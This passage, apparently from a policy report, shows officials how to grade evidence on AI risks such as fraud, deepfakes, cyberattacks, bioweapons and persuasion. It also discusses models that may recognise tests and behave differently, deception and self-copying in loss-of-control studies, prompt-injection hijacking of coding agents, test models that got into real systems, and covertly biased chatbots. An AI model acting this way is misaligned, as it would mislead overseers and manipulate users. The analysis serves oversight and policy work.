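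A minister can't learn from any of this how dangerous AI will be, because people can expect AI to have a large effect without expecting a bad one. In the same round, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### Forecasts by machines

A ministry that wants forecasts no longer has to recruit people to make them. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters on questions whose answers are known within months. One question in spring 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, down from 20 points a year earlier.

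Wilson treats the result as a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The result does not prove the teams are equally good, and four of the professionals beat every individual bot. But it fits with a separate July finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

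The choice of bots matters a good deal. A team of all 274 bots did 12 points worse than the professionals. The team in the spring comparison consisted of bots that had finished in the top ten, which nobody could have known beforehand. If Metaculus chose the summer team in the same way, a ministry picking its bots in advance should expect a somewhat worse result.

The bots can give a ministry a quick second opinion on questions such as whether hospitals will report more cyberattacks next quarter than this one. Officials can record the bots' probabilities beside their own and compare Brier scores after a year to see which forecasts to trust. This comparison doesn't support a bot's estimate of the chance of extinction, for the same reasons it wouldn't support a person's.

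### Scenarios are not probabilities

Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD to give policymakers a more specific picture of the years to 2030. A forecast gives the probability of an event, and people can later check whether it happened, while a scenario describes one way things could go. The OECD's four scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which combined published research, expert interviews and extrapolation from past trends.

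| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, within limits that people set |
| Progress accelerates | Equal or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots still mostly lag behind |

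Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of the four, and chose not to assign them probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress. Some of those experts, including Bengio, also worked on the Safety Report, so the two documents are not independent sources on this point.

Listing four scenarios gives no reason to assign each a 25% chance, or to assume that the middle two are the most likely. Hobbs and colleagues describe AGI and superintelligence as two variants of the fastest scenario, acceleration. If they had listed the variants separately, there would have been five scenarios, and giving each an equal chance would have raised the chance of acceleration from 25% to 40% without any new evidence.

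The scenarios also use information only up to October 2025. METR's result for Mythos shows that AI kept improving after that, so the first scenario now requires a later stall.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, describes its scenarios as tools for "stress-testing" policy. To do this, officials ask how a policy would perform in every scenario, including those they think unlikely. A ten-year programme to train junior programmers looks sensible if progress stalls, but doubtful if AI can do a month's programming by 2030. A duty to report serious AI incidents would impose little burden if progress stalls and could be very valuable if AI advances that far. Officials who choose the training programme anyway could decide now what would make them reconsider, such as an independent test in which AI reliably completes a week's work.

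## How can confidence in a claim be graded?

An adviser who calls a risk "unlikely" may mean that good evidence puts its probability at 10%, or that hardly anyone has studied it, and the minister needs to know which. Likelihood is the probability that something will happen, and confidence is how well the evidence supports a claim about it. Most people would be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but nobody could be nearly as confident that there is a 50% chance AI will let novices make a biological weapon by 2030.

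Climate scientists, doctors and intelligence analysts have each developed rules for grading claims in their own fields. Each set of rules deals with a problem that also affects the evidence on AI.

### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC needed common rules because its reports combine physics, ecology and economics, and the groups responsible for them had expressed uncertainty in different ways. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) asked every team to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also asked teams to rate agreement as low, medium or high.

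The team uses these ratings to choose a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula converts the ratings into a confidence level, but more evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those ratings without a confidence level.

Likelihood has its own scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Teams should use this scale only when they can estimate a probability and have high or very high confidence in the finding. They should not write "about as likely as not", which means 33–66%, to say that they don't know. For example, putting the chance of an AI disaster at 50% because the experts had no idea would break this rule.

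Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest grading a condition separately from what follows from it. For example, an official could have high confidence that people would struggle to stop a highly capable AI system if it had harmful goals, but low confidence that any system will have such goals. A single grade would hide this difference.

Each grade needs a "traceable account", a passage explaining how the team based the grade on the evidence. The guidance also recommends that team members write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. A ministry could adopt both practices immediately at almost no cost.

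The system suits a large body of research that stays relevant for years, but even climate research is becoming too large for it. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, notes that the number of studies the IPCC cited was equal to 60% of the climate research in a leading index for its first assessment, but only about 15% for its sixth. Some of that fall may reflect a preference for better studies.

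AI research goes out of date much faster. Agreement is also harder to interpret, since researchers may agree only because they have all read the same company document.

### GRADE and the size of an effect

Health organisations used many incompatible grading systems. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, an informal group began work on a common one in 2000, and more than 120 organisations now use or endorse it. The system is called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

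GRADE has four levels. "High" means that reviewers are very confident that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. "Low" means that it may well be substantially different, and "very low" means that it probably is. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons, usually by one level each, or by two if the problem is severe.

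| Reason to lower the rating | Example from medicine | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients know who received the drug | Volunteers hold back the tasks they most want AI for |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | One study finds that AI helps novices, another that it doesn't |
| Indirectness | Researchers measure bone density instead of fractures | Volunteers culture harmless bacteria instead of a pathogen |
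| Imprecision | Too few patients | Too few volunteers |
| Publication bias | Trials that found no effect stay in a drawer | A developer publishes only some of its tests |

Reviewers can raise a rating if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or if the likely biases would have worked against the result.

Reviewers of medical evidence grade their certainty about each outcome separately. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of compression stockings on long flights. Certainty is high that the stockings prevent symptomless blood clots. It is moderate for clots in surface veins, because the results did not rule out a small increase in these clots with stockings. It is low for leg swelling, partly because the people measuring the legs knew who had worn stockings.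 None of the 2,821 travellers developed a deep clot with symptoms, so the trials could not show whether stockings prevent the clots that passengers worry about most.

Suppose a randomised trial with 40 volunteers finds that AI helps novices to culture harmless bacteria. As evidence that AI helps novices to make a pathogen, the trial would start with a rating of high. It would lose two levels for indirectness, because the bacteria are a substitute for the pathogen and the developer has since replaced the model. It would lose a third for imprecision, because the trial is small. The final rating would be very low, even if the researchers made no mistakes. That rating does not mean that the effect is small, and a newer model might help more.

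Another reason GRADE fits AI badly is that it grades estimates of how large an effect is. A scale for AI risks also needs a way to record that a harm has happened, such as a voice-cloning fraud proved in court, even when nobody has measured how often it happens.

GRADE has no separate level for expert opinion. The handbook describes it as an interpretation of evidence, so graders need to identify the evidence the experts were interpreting. In surveys about human extinction, that evidence is mostly theory and extrapolation.

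### Directive 203 and sources that may mislead

Intelligence analysts often work with sources who have reasons to lie, and must reach a judgement before anyone can prove them right. In October 2002, American agencies produced a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that expressed confidence without defining the term. Congress responded to that estimate and to the attacks of September 2001 by requiring checks on how analysts express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 implemented the requirement in 2007.

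The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out the current rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias. They must separate information from assumptions and consider other explanations. Where appropriate, they should say what new facts would change their judgement, and explain any change from an earlier one.

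For likelihood, the directive gives seven bands of probability. They differ from the IPCC's, even where the words are the same.

| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". So a briefing that uses such words should include the percentages.

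The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them, but it doesn't define the confidence levels. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a critique dating from 2019, found that agencies mostly agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but not on what they meant, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". Without definitions, analysts can easily avoid committing themselves.

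The critique also gives an example of a nonsensical pairing, in which analysts judge that one imaginary country will "almost certainly" invade another but have low confidence in this judgement. If the evidence is that weak, they have no grounds for near certainty. The same applies to anyone who is almost certain that AI will, or won't, cause a catastrophe but admits that the evidence is thin.

The two systems give different advice when the evidence is weak. The IPCC would usually withhold a probability, while the directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. For most questions about future AI, the IPCC's approach is more cautious, but it could leave a minister with no estimate. The directive's approach is more useful, as long as the minister also reads the sentence about confidence.

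Of the three systems, Directive 203 deals best with sources that have a stake in the conclusion, and its rules would improve most briefings that quote an AI company. But a ministry, unlike an intelligence agency, has no covert sources inside the company to reveal what it omitted. Analysts who forecast an invasion can also study earlier invasions, whereas there has never been an AI catastrophe.

### An attempt to grade the evidence on AI

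*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for grading the evidence on one AI risk, loss of control. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as the ability to copy itself or a tendency to deceive people. Three authors separately rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure (construct validity), whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the test. They decided the final ratings by majority.

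A single rating of "insufficient" made a study "speculative", whatever its other ratings. Studies with mostly cautionary ratings counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and only those with mostly good ratings could count as strong evidence. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They stress that this rating describes the evidence and doesn't mean the risk is improbable.

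Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, so their modest conclusion is more credible than an alarming one would have been. But the conclusion covers only models available up to mid-2025.

Their results also show how much a grade can depend on who assigns it. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because they judged that the evidence leaned against it. Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". An official who saw only the label would not know how easily it could change.

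For the most dangerous abilities, the evidence may never reach the top grade. Researchers can't responsibly release an AI system onto the internet to see whether it copies itself faster than people can delete it. Uuk and colleagues call this a ceiling on feasible evidence. A low grade may therefore reflect limits on the tests researchers are allowed to run as much as the abilities of AI.

### What a clean test is worth

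Grades summarise a body of evidence. An official can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a single result, such as a test that finds nothing, should change their confidence in a claim.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an official puts the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability at 20%. A test detects the capability 70% of the time when it is present, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. The model passes. A dangerous model would pass 30% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time, so

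chance that a model that passes is dangerous = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 8%.

The table illustrates the result with 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous, and shows what happens if the test is worse at detecting danger.

| Dangerous models the test detects | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 720 | 8% |
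| 30% | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| 10% | 180 | 720 | 20% |

Detection could fall to 30% if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently during it. The official would see the same clean result, but the chance that the model is dangerous would be twice as high, and not far below the original 20%. If detection fell to 10%, dangerous and harmless models would pass equally often, so the test would be useless.

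"We found no evidence of risk" can therefore mean that people searched well and found nothing, that they searched badly, or that nobody searched. The chance of danger would be about 8% after a good search, about 16% after a bad one, and still 20% if nobody searched. Before relying on such a statement, an official should ask how likely the test was to find the danger if it was there. Testers can estimate this by training a model to have the dangerous capability and hide it, then checking whether the test finds it. If they have never tried this, they don't know how much a clean result should lower their estimate of the risk.

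The problem also arises with real tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an analysis of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not cause certain kinds of harm. The company had tested the model on simpler substitutes for the real tasks. According to the analysis, the results were only weak evidence that the model lacked the stealth of the most skilled people.

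A second test helps if it can catch what the first one missed. With the original figures, two independent clean results would lower the chance of danger to about 3%. If the model recognises both tests by the same clue, a second clean result barely lowers that chance further.

### Why five articles can be one source

News reports that all rely on the same account do not independently confirm it. Suppose an AI company publishes a report about an attack that its model helped to carry out, and five newspapers write about it, but their reporters saw nothing that the company had not seen first. If the company was mistaken, all five newspapers are mistaken too, so an adviser would be wrong to tell the minister that six sources confirm the attack.

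Bayes' rule shows how large the error can be. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is true, and that the company would be twice as likely to publish its report if the claim were true as if it were false. The report should raise the estimate to 33%. Five independent reports of that quality would raise it to 89%. An official who counts five articles about one report as five independent reports would therefore estimate an 89% chance that the claim is true, when the estimate should be 33%.

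Tracing each article back to whoever saw the data shows whether it is an additional source. Articles that share an unusual figure or the same quotation probably have the same origin. An article counts as an additional source only if its reporter found evidence that did not come from the company, such as a victim's own records.

The problem is harder to spot among experts. Five professors may hold the same opinion because they studied the question separately, or because they attended the same briefing. Even studies by different teams can share a flaw if they all use the same benchmark. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that evidence is generally most robust when it comes from several independent lines of good quality. People forget to check for independence more often than for the other conditions.

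### A scale for AI risk claims

The scale below synthesizes these systems, and no official body has adopted it. Like GRADE, it starts from the type of evidence, but it also includes a place for harms that have happened but that nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues similarly separate risks with documented harms from those that are more uncertain but could be severe.

| Grade | What it requires | What an official can say |
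|---|---|---|
| Documented and measured | Harm outside the laboratory, with sound data on its scale and on AI's contribution | "AI causes roughly this much harm" |
| Documented, not measured | Well-attested cases, but no reliable figures for scale or AI's contribution | "This happens, but we don't know how much" |
| Shown in the laboratory | Tests or trials in which AI does it, or helps people do it | "This is possible with these systems" |
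| Argued from theory | Reasoning from trends, mechanisms or expert judgement, with a crucial step that nobody has shown | "This could happen if these assumptions hold" |

The official then records high, medium or low confidence that the evidence supports the claim at that grade. High confidence requires at least two independent sources, or one that outsiders have been able to check thoroughly, and no serious conflict between findings. Medium means the evidence is good but has one important weakness, such as a single source with a stake in the result or a test that only partly matches the claim. Low means the evidence has several such weaknesses. For a theoretical argument, confidence depends on whether the assumptions are plausible and whether critics have found a serious gap in the reasoning.

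Each grade needs a date and a one-sentence explanation, and applies only to the exact wording of the claim. The grade does not indicate how likely or how severe the harm is. A claim argued from theory can concern a far greater harm than a claim backed by measurements, and it may turn out to be true.

The claim "Attackers have used AI to carry out most of the work in a cyber intrusion" rests mainly on the November 2025 case in which an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort. The intrusion happened outside a laboratory, so the claim belongs under "documented, not measured".

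In February 2026, confidence in the figure would have been low, because the developer was its only source and there is no standard way to measure "effort" in an intrusion. The developer also had an interest in appearing both powerful and vigilant. Newspaper coverage of the case, however wide, did not add to the evidence.

By December 2026 the evidence is better. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which hears from victims as well as companies, has reported a wave of attacks by people using AI agents. Independent tests have also shown that AI systems can find and exploit flaws with little or no help. But neither source shows what share of the work AI did in a real intrusion, so a fair grade is "documented, not measured, medium confidence, December 2026". Confidence would rise to high if a victim's records confirmed the developer's account, and would fall if there were evidence that people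 had done more of the work than the developer reported.

A small change in wording would change the grade. "AI now does most of the work in cyberattacks" is a claim about attacks in general, and nobody has the figures to support it. At best it extrapolates from a few cases, so its grade would be "argued from theory, low confidence".

### Does grading hide value judgements?

Some critics would object that a grade looks like a measurement but also reflects a judgment about which mistakes are worse. A strict standard of proof prevents false alarms but causes some real dangers to be missed, and a looser one does the opposite. Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in the IPCC's findings. Someone who demands measured harm before taking a risk seriously has already decided that a false alarm is worse than a missed danger.

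Uuk and colleagues add that applying the same standard to every risk can lead regulators to underestimate some of them. Fraud leaves victims and bank records, whereas loss of control would have complicated causes and may leave no evidence until it is too late. The evidence for it will therefore look weaker even if the danger is just as great. They conclude that regulators should expect different levels of evidence for different risks.

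The usual reply is that people make these judgements anyway. An official who writes "serious concerns" or "little evidence" has also chosen a standard, without stating it. According to GRADE's handbook, its categories are somewhat arbitrary and two careful reviewers may disagree, but the system's great merit is that reviewers must state their judgements openly, where others can challenge them.

That reply is convincing only if the grade comes with reasons. A bare "low confidence" may be worse than no grade, because it sounds more scientific than an ordinary adjective but is just as hard to dispute. Uuk and colleagues are right that some risks deserve attention on weaker evidence, but officials should allow for that when deciding what to do, without changing the grade. If they raise the grade to justify spending on a precaution, the next minister will think the evidence has improved.

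## Which claims about AI misuse are well supported?

Criminals already use AI to steal money and to make sexual images of people without their consent, and both harms are well documented. The evidence is more mixed for cyberattacks and political persuasion. AI clearly helps with both, but people dispute how much. The evidence is most limited for biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest. The claims people repeat about each of these misuses tend to go further than the evidence, and narrower versions are usually better supported.

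### Fraud and sexual imagery

The popular claim about fraud is that deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video) have caused an epidemic of scams. Bengio and colleagues describe documented cases of executives authorising transfers of millions to fraudsters, and of ordinary people sending smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In one experiment, listeners mistook an AI clone of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time, which helps explain how such calls succeed.

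The claim that criminals use AI to impersonate people and take their money deserves the grade "documented, not measured", with high confidence, because the cases come from many unconnected victims. Nobody has reliable figures on the scale of the problem, so the evidence can't establish that it is an "epidemic". Victims, including companies, often keep quiet out of embarrassment. The OECD's incident monitor shows a large rise since 2021 in reports involving AI-generated content, but some of that rise may be due to growing press interest in AI.

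Banks could help improve the evidence grade by asking every fraud victim the same questions from year to year, such as whether the criminal sounded or looked like someone the victim knew. The answers would show a trend, but not how much AI had added to the criminals' takings, because criminals were phoning grandparents and pretending to be a grandchild in trouble long before anyone could clone a voice.

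Researchers have made more progress in studying sexual imagery. The first three figures in the table come from Bengio and colleagues, and the last two from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic | The mix of videos | How many videos or victims there are |
| 15% of UK adults say they have seen deepfake pornographic images | How many people have noticed such images | How many people the images show |
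| 2.2% of over 16,000 people in ten countries say someone made intimate images of them without consent | Victims who know about it | Victims who don't |
| 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had images of them turned into sexual deepfakes | An estimate of the number of victims | The rest of the world |
| Over 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 | What one organisation, the Internet Watch Foundation, assessed | Everything it never saw |

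The 96% figure is the easiest for campaigners to misuse, because it sounds like a measure of how common the abuse is. It is a proportion, so it would be the same whether there were a thousand such videos or a billion. It also comes from a single study, although the chapter's list of key points attributes it to "studies".

The 2.2% figure comes closest to measuring true prevalence. It represents about 350 people, enough to keep the sampling error small, so the main doubt is whether respondents knew what others had done with their photographs.

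Claims about the trend are less well supported than claims about the harm. The UN panel writes that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is "increasing exponentially", but its passage on children's rights gives the number of images for only one year. Pupils have used "nudify" apps on photographs of classmates, but Bengio and colleagues find it unclear how common this is in schools overall. One study they cite is based on interviews with 17 American educators, which is enough to show that some teachers are worried but not how many pupils are affected.

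The grade is again "documented, not measured, high confidence". If researchers simply repeated the ten-country survey every year with the same questions, the claim could move up to "documented and measured". Ministers do not have to wait for that to help victims, since a fake sexual image can do harm even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### Cyberattacks: more of them, or new kinds?

The claim that a spying campaign was "AI-run" comes from an intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attacker reportedly automated 80–90% of the effort. "AI-run" overstates even Anthropic's account, in which people made the critical decisions. The percentage also depends on what counts as effort. If an AI system sends a thousand commands and a person makes ten choices about where it goes next, the system did 99% of the work if every action counts equally, but perhaps half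 if the choices count for more. The narrower claim that attackers used AI for most of the work in an intrusion still merits medium confidence.

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems still ran irrelevant commands, lost track of an operation and failed to recover from simple errors without help. What AI can do alone has since changed. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four leading developers reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These were tests that went wrong, so they do not show that criminals let AI work unsupervised, but they make it hard to argue that AI cannot get into a real system without a person guiding each step.

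A second claim is that the number of AI-assisted attacks is rising. The best evidence is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the 24 November post in which Britain's NCSC described "a marked rise" since September. According to Martin, the attackers used software designed for "red teams", the security staff who attack an organisation to find its weaknesses. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these red-team tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission.

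"A marked rise" does not specify the size of the increase. In late September, Martin was still reporting that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of security fixes. Some of the later increase may be due to organisations looking for traces of a new tool once they hear about it. In the agency's favour, it volunteered that the tools gave attackers no new capability, even though alarm would help it persuade people to secure their computers.

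That admission bears on a third claim, that AI has created new kinds of attack. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, rejected it in Martin's article of 3 November, saying the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale. Bengio and colleagues had also found that AI mainly sped up existing methods or increased their scale. The nearest thing to an exception was experimental malware that, while running, prompts an AI service to write code that evades antivirus software. Its users lose that ability as soon as the AI provider suspends their account.

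Attacks on AI systems themselves are different because the target is new. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or a code repository, and an AI agent that reads them may follow them. The UN panel reports that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. That figure is for the most successful case, and the typical rate may be much lower. Even so, a ministry that gives an AI agent access to its files takes on a risk it did not have before.

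Defenders are finding and fixing many more software flaws than before, and people also cite this as evidence of a coming wave of attacks. Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that most of the world's servers use, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. The UN panel reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. (The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but its figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%.) Attackers can use these flaws only against people who have not installed the fixes, and when Horne spoke, experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation.

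British officials expect AI to lead to more cyberattacks of familiar kinds. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency forecast in June that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Reports from this autumn suggest this may already have begun.

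| Claim | Grade, December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and states use AI in cyberattacks | Documented, not measured; high confidence | Sound data on AI's share of attacks would raise the grade |
| AI-assisted attacks have increased since September 2026 | Documented, not measured; medium confidence | Monthly counts that use one definition throughout |
| AI has increased the total damage from cyberattacks | Argued from theory; low confidence | Data on losses that separate AI-assisted attacks from others |
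| Attackers use AI to create new kinds of attack | Argued from theory; low confidence | An intrusion by a method that investigators had never seen |
| Attackers can hijack AI agents with hidden instructions | Shown in the laboratory; medium confidence | Well-attested cases with real victims |

The claim in the third row does not follow from the first two, because an attacker who switches to AI may do the same damage more cheaply. Politicians most often go wrong on this row because it seems to follow. The withdrawn paper on ransomware reported a figure for AI's share of one type of attack, and its failure shows how hard that share is to measure.

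The distinction between more attacks and new kinds of attack also affects government spending. If attackers are exploiting old weaknesses faster, a government gets the most from replacing old computers and installing fixes promptly. New kinds of attack would justify spending more on research into new defences.

### Biological weapons

There is no good support for the claim that AI can teach anybody to make a biological weapon, or for the opposite claim that it offers nothing beyond a web search.

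The alarming claim is based on what developers did in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra protections because of biological and chemical risks. OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach" and acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence", while Google DeepMind acted after a model set off an early-warning alert in its tests. Like Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4, these decisions show that the companies could not rule out the danger. The UN panel writes that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but that the actual extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

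The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by the organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

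Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to prove that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

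Such a result should change anyone's mind only a little. Suppose an official thought it equally likely that AI doubles a novice's odds of success and that it makes no difference. The trial would detect no effect 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. By Bayes' rule, after a trial that detected no effect, the official should lower the estimated probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

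Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. In the task with the clearest gap, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it makes a tenfold effect from those models very unlikely.

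The trial also illustrates the gap between a model's test performance and its usefulness in practice. Participants in the AI group could use OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. An expert who writes a test question knows what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, but many of these novices could do neither. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the people with AI came to think it less useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

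In a companion study, subject specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Both predictions were too high, and the internet group did better than the AI group.

The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But the models are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members would welcome a reassuring answer, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

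The more worrying study that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which AI gave "substantial assistance" with substitute tasks, comes from Anthropic's own document on Claude Opus 4. The Safety Report appeared about two weeks before the Active Site results, so its account of biological risk includes the company's finding but not the independent one. The two findings may be compatible. Hong and colleagues note that most earlier public studies asked people to plan or look things up, and AI may help more with those tasks than with work done by hand.

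*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes another computer-based study, in which 57 novices, ten of them with no scientific background, worked on tasks from eight benchmarks. Such a study is cheaper and quicker than eight weeks in a laboratory, and it can test newer models sooner. But even a large effect would not show whether the same people could do the practical work.

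The claim that AI modestly helps novices with practical biology is graded "shown in the laboratory, low confidence", because the estimate is imprecise, the tasks are substitutes for the real ones, and the models are old. The claim that AI enables a novice to make a biological weapon is graded "argued from theory, low confidence", because nobody has shown the crucial step. A larger trial with the models of late 2026 could change both grades, and ministers could fund one. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or people who already have the skills. A trial of novices cannot settle that, so ministers would also need to find out how much AI helps trained scientists.

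### Political persuasion

People often claim that AI can swing elections. Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on this, mainly because one measured what happens in a persuasive conversation and the other also measured how often such conversations occur.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI was better than people at changing strangers' opinions on British policy questions. The four experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

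| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of the 56) | 9.7 |
| AI | About 14 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

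AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers, who came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier conversations also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

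These participants had agreed to talk for about 14 minutes with someone trying to persuade them, which few voters would do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic worry, that a company could secretly bias a chatbot that people use every day. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a neutral version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

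The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The uncertainty range for the covert effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question may be zero. On a fuller three-question scale, the covert effect was small but probably real, and the effect of the open conversation was about ten times as large, so the "21 to 1" comparison exaggerates the difference.

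The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested topics of conversation, but 40% of the covert group still never saw the argument. If those people's opinions did not change, the effect on the rest was about 1.7 times the group's average, which is about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So passing remarks also seem to persuade less than a sustained argument, even when people see them.

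Another weakness of the comparison is that Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, when the effect was strongest. If the effect faded as much as AI's did in the British experiments, the 21 points would shrink to about 3 within a year. That is much closer to the covert result, though the two studies covered different issues and countries.

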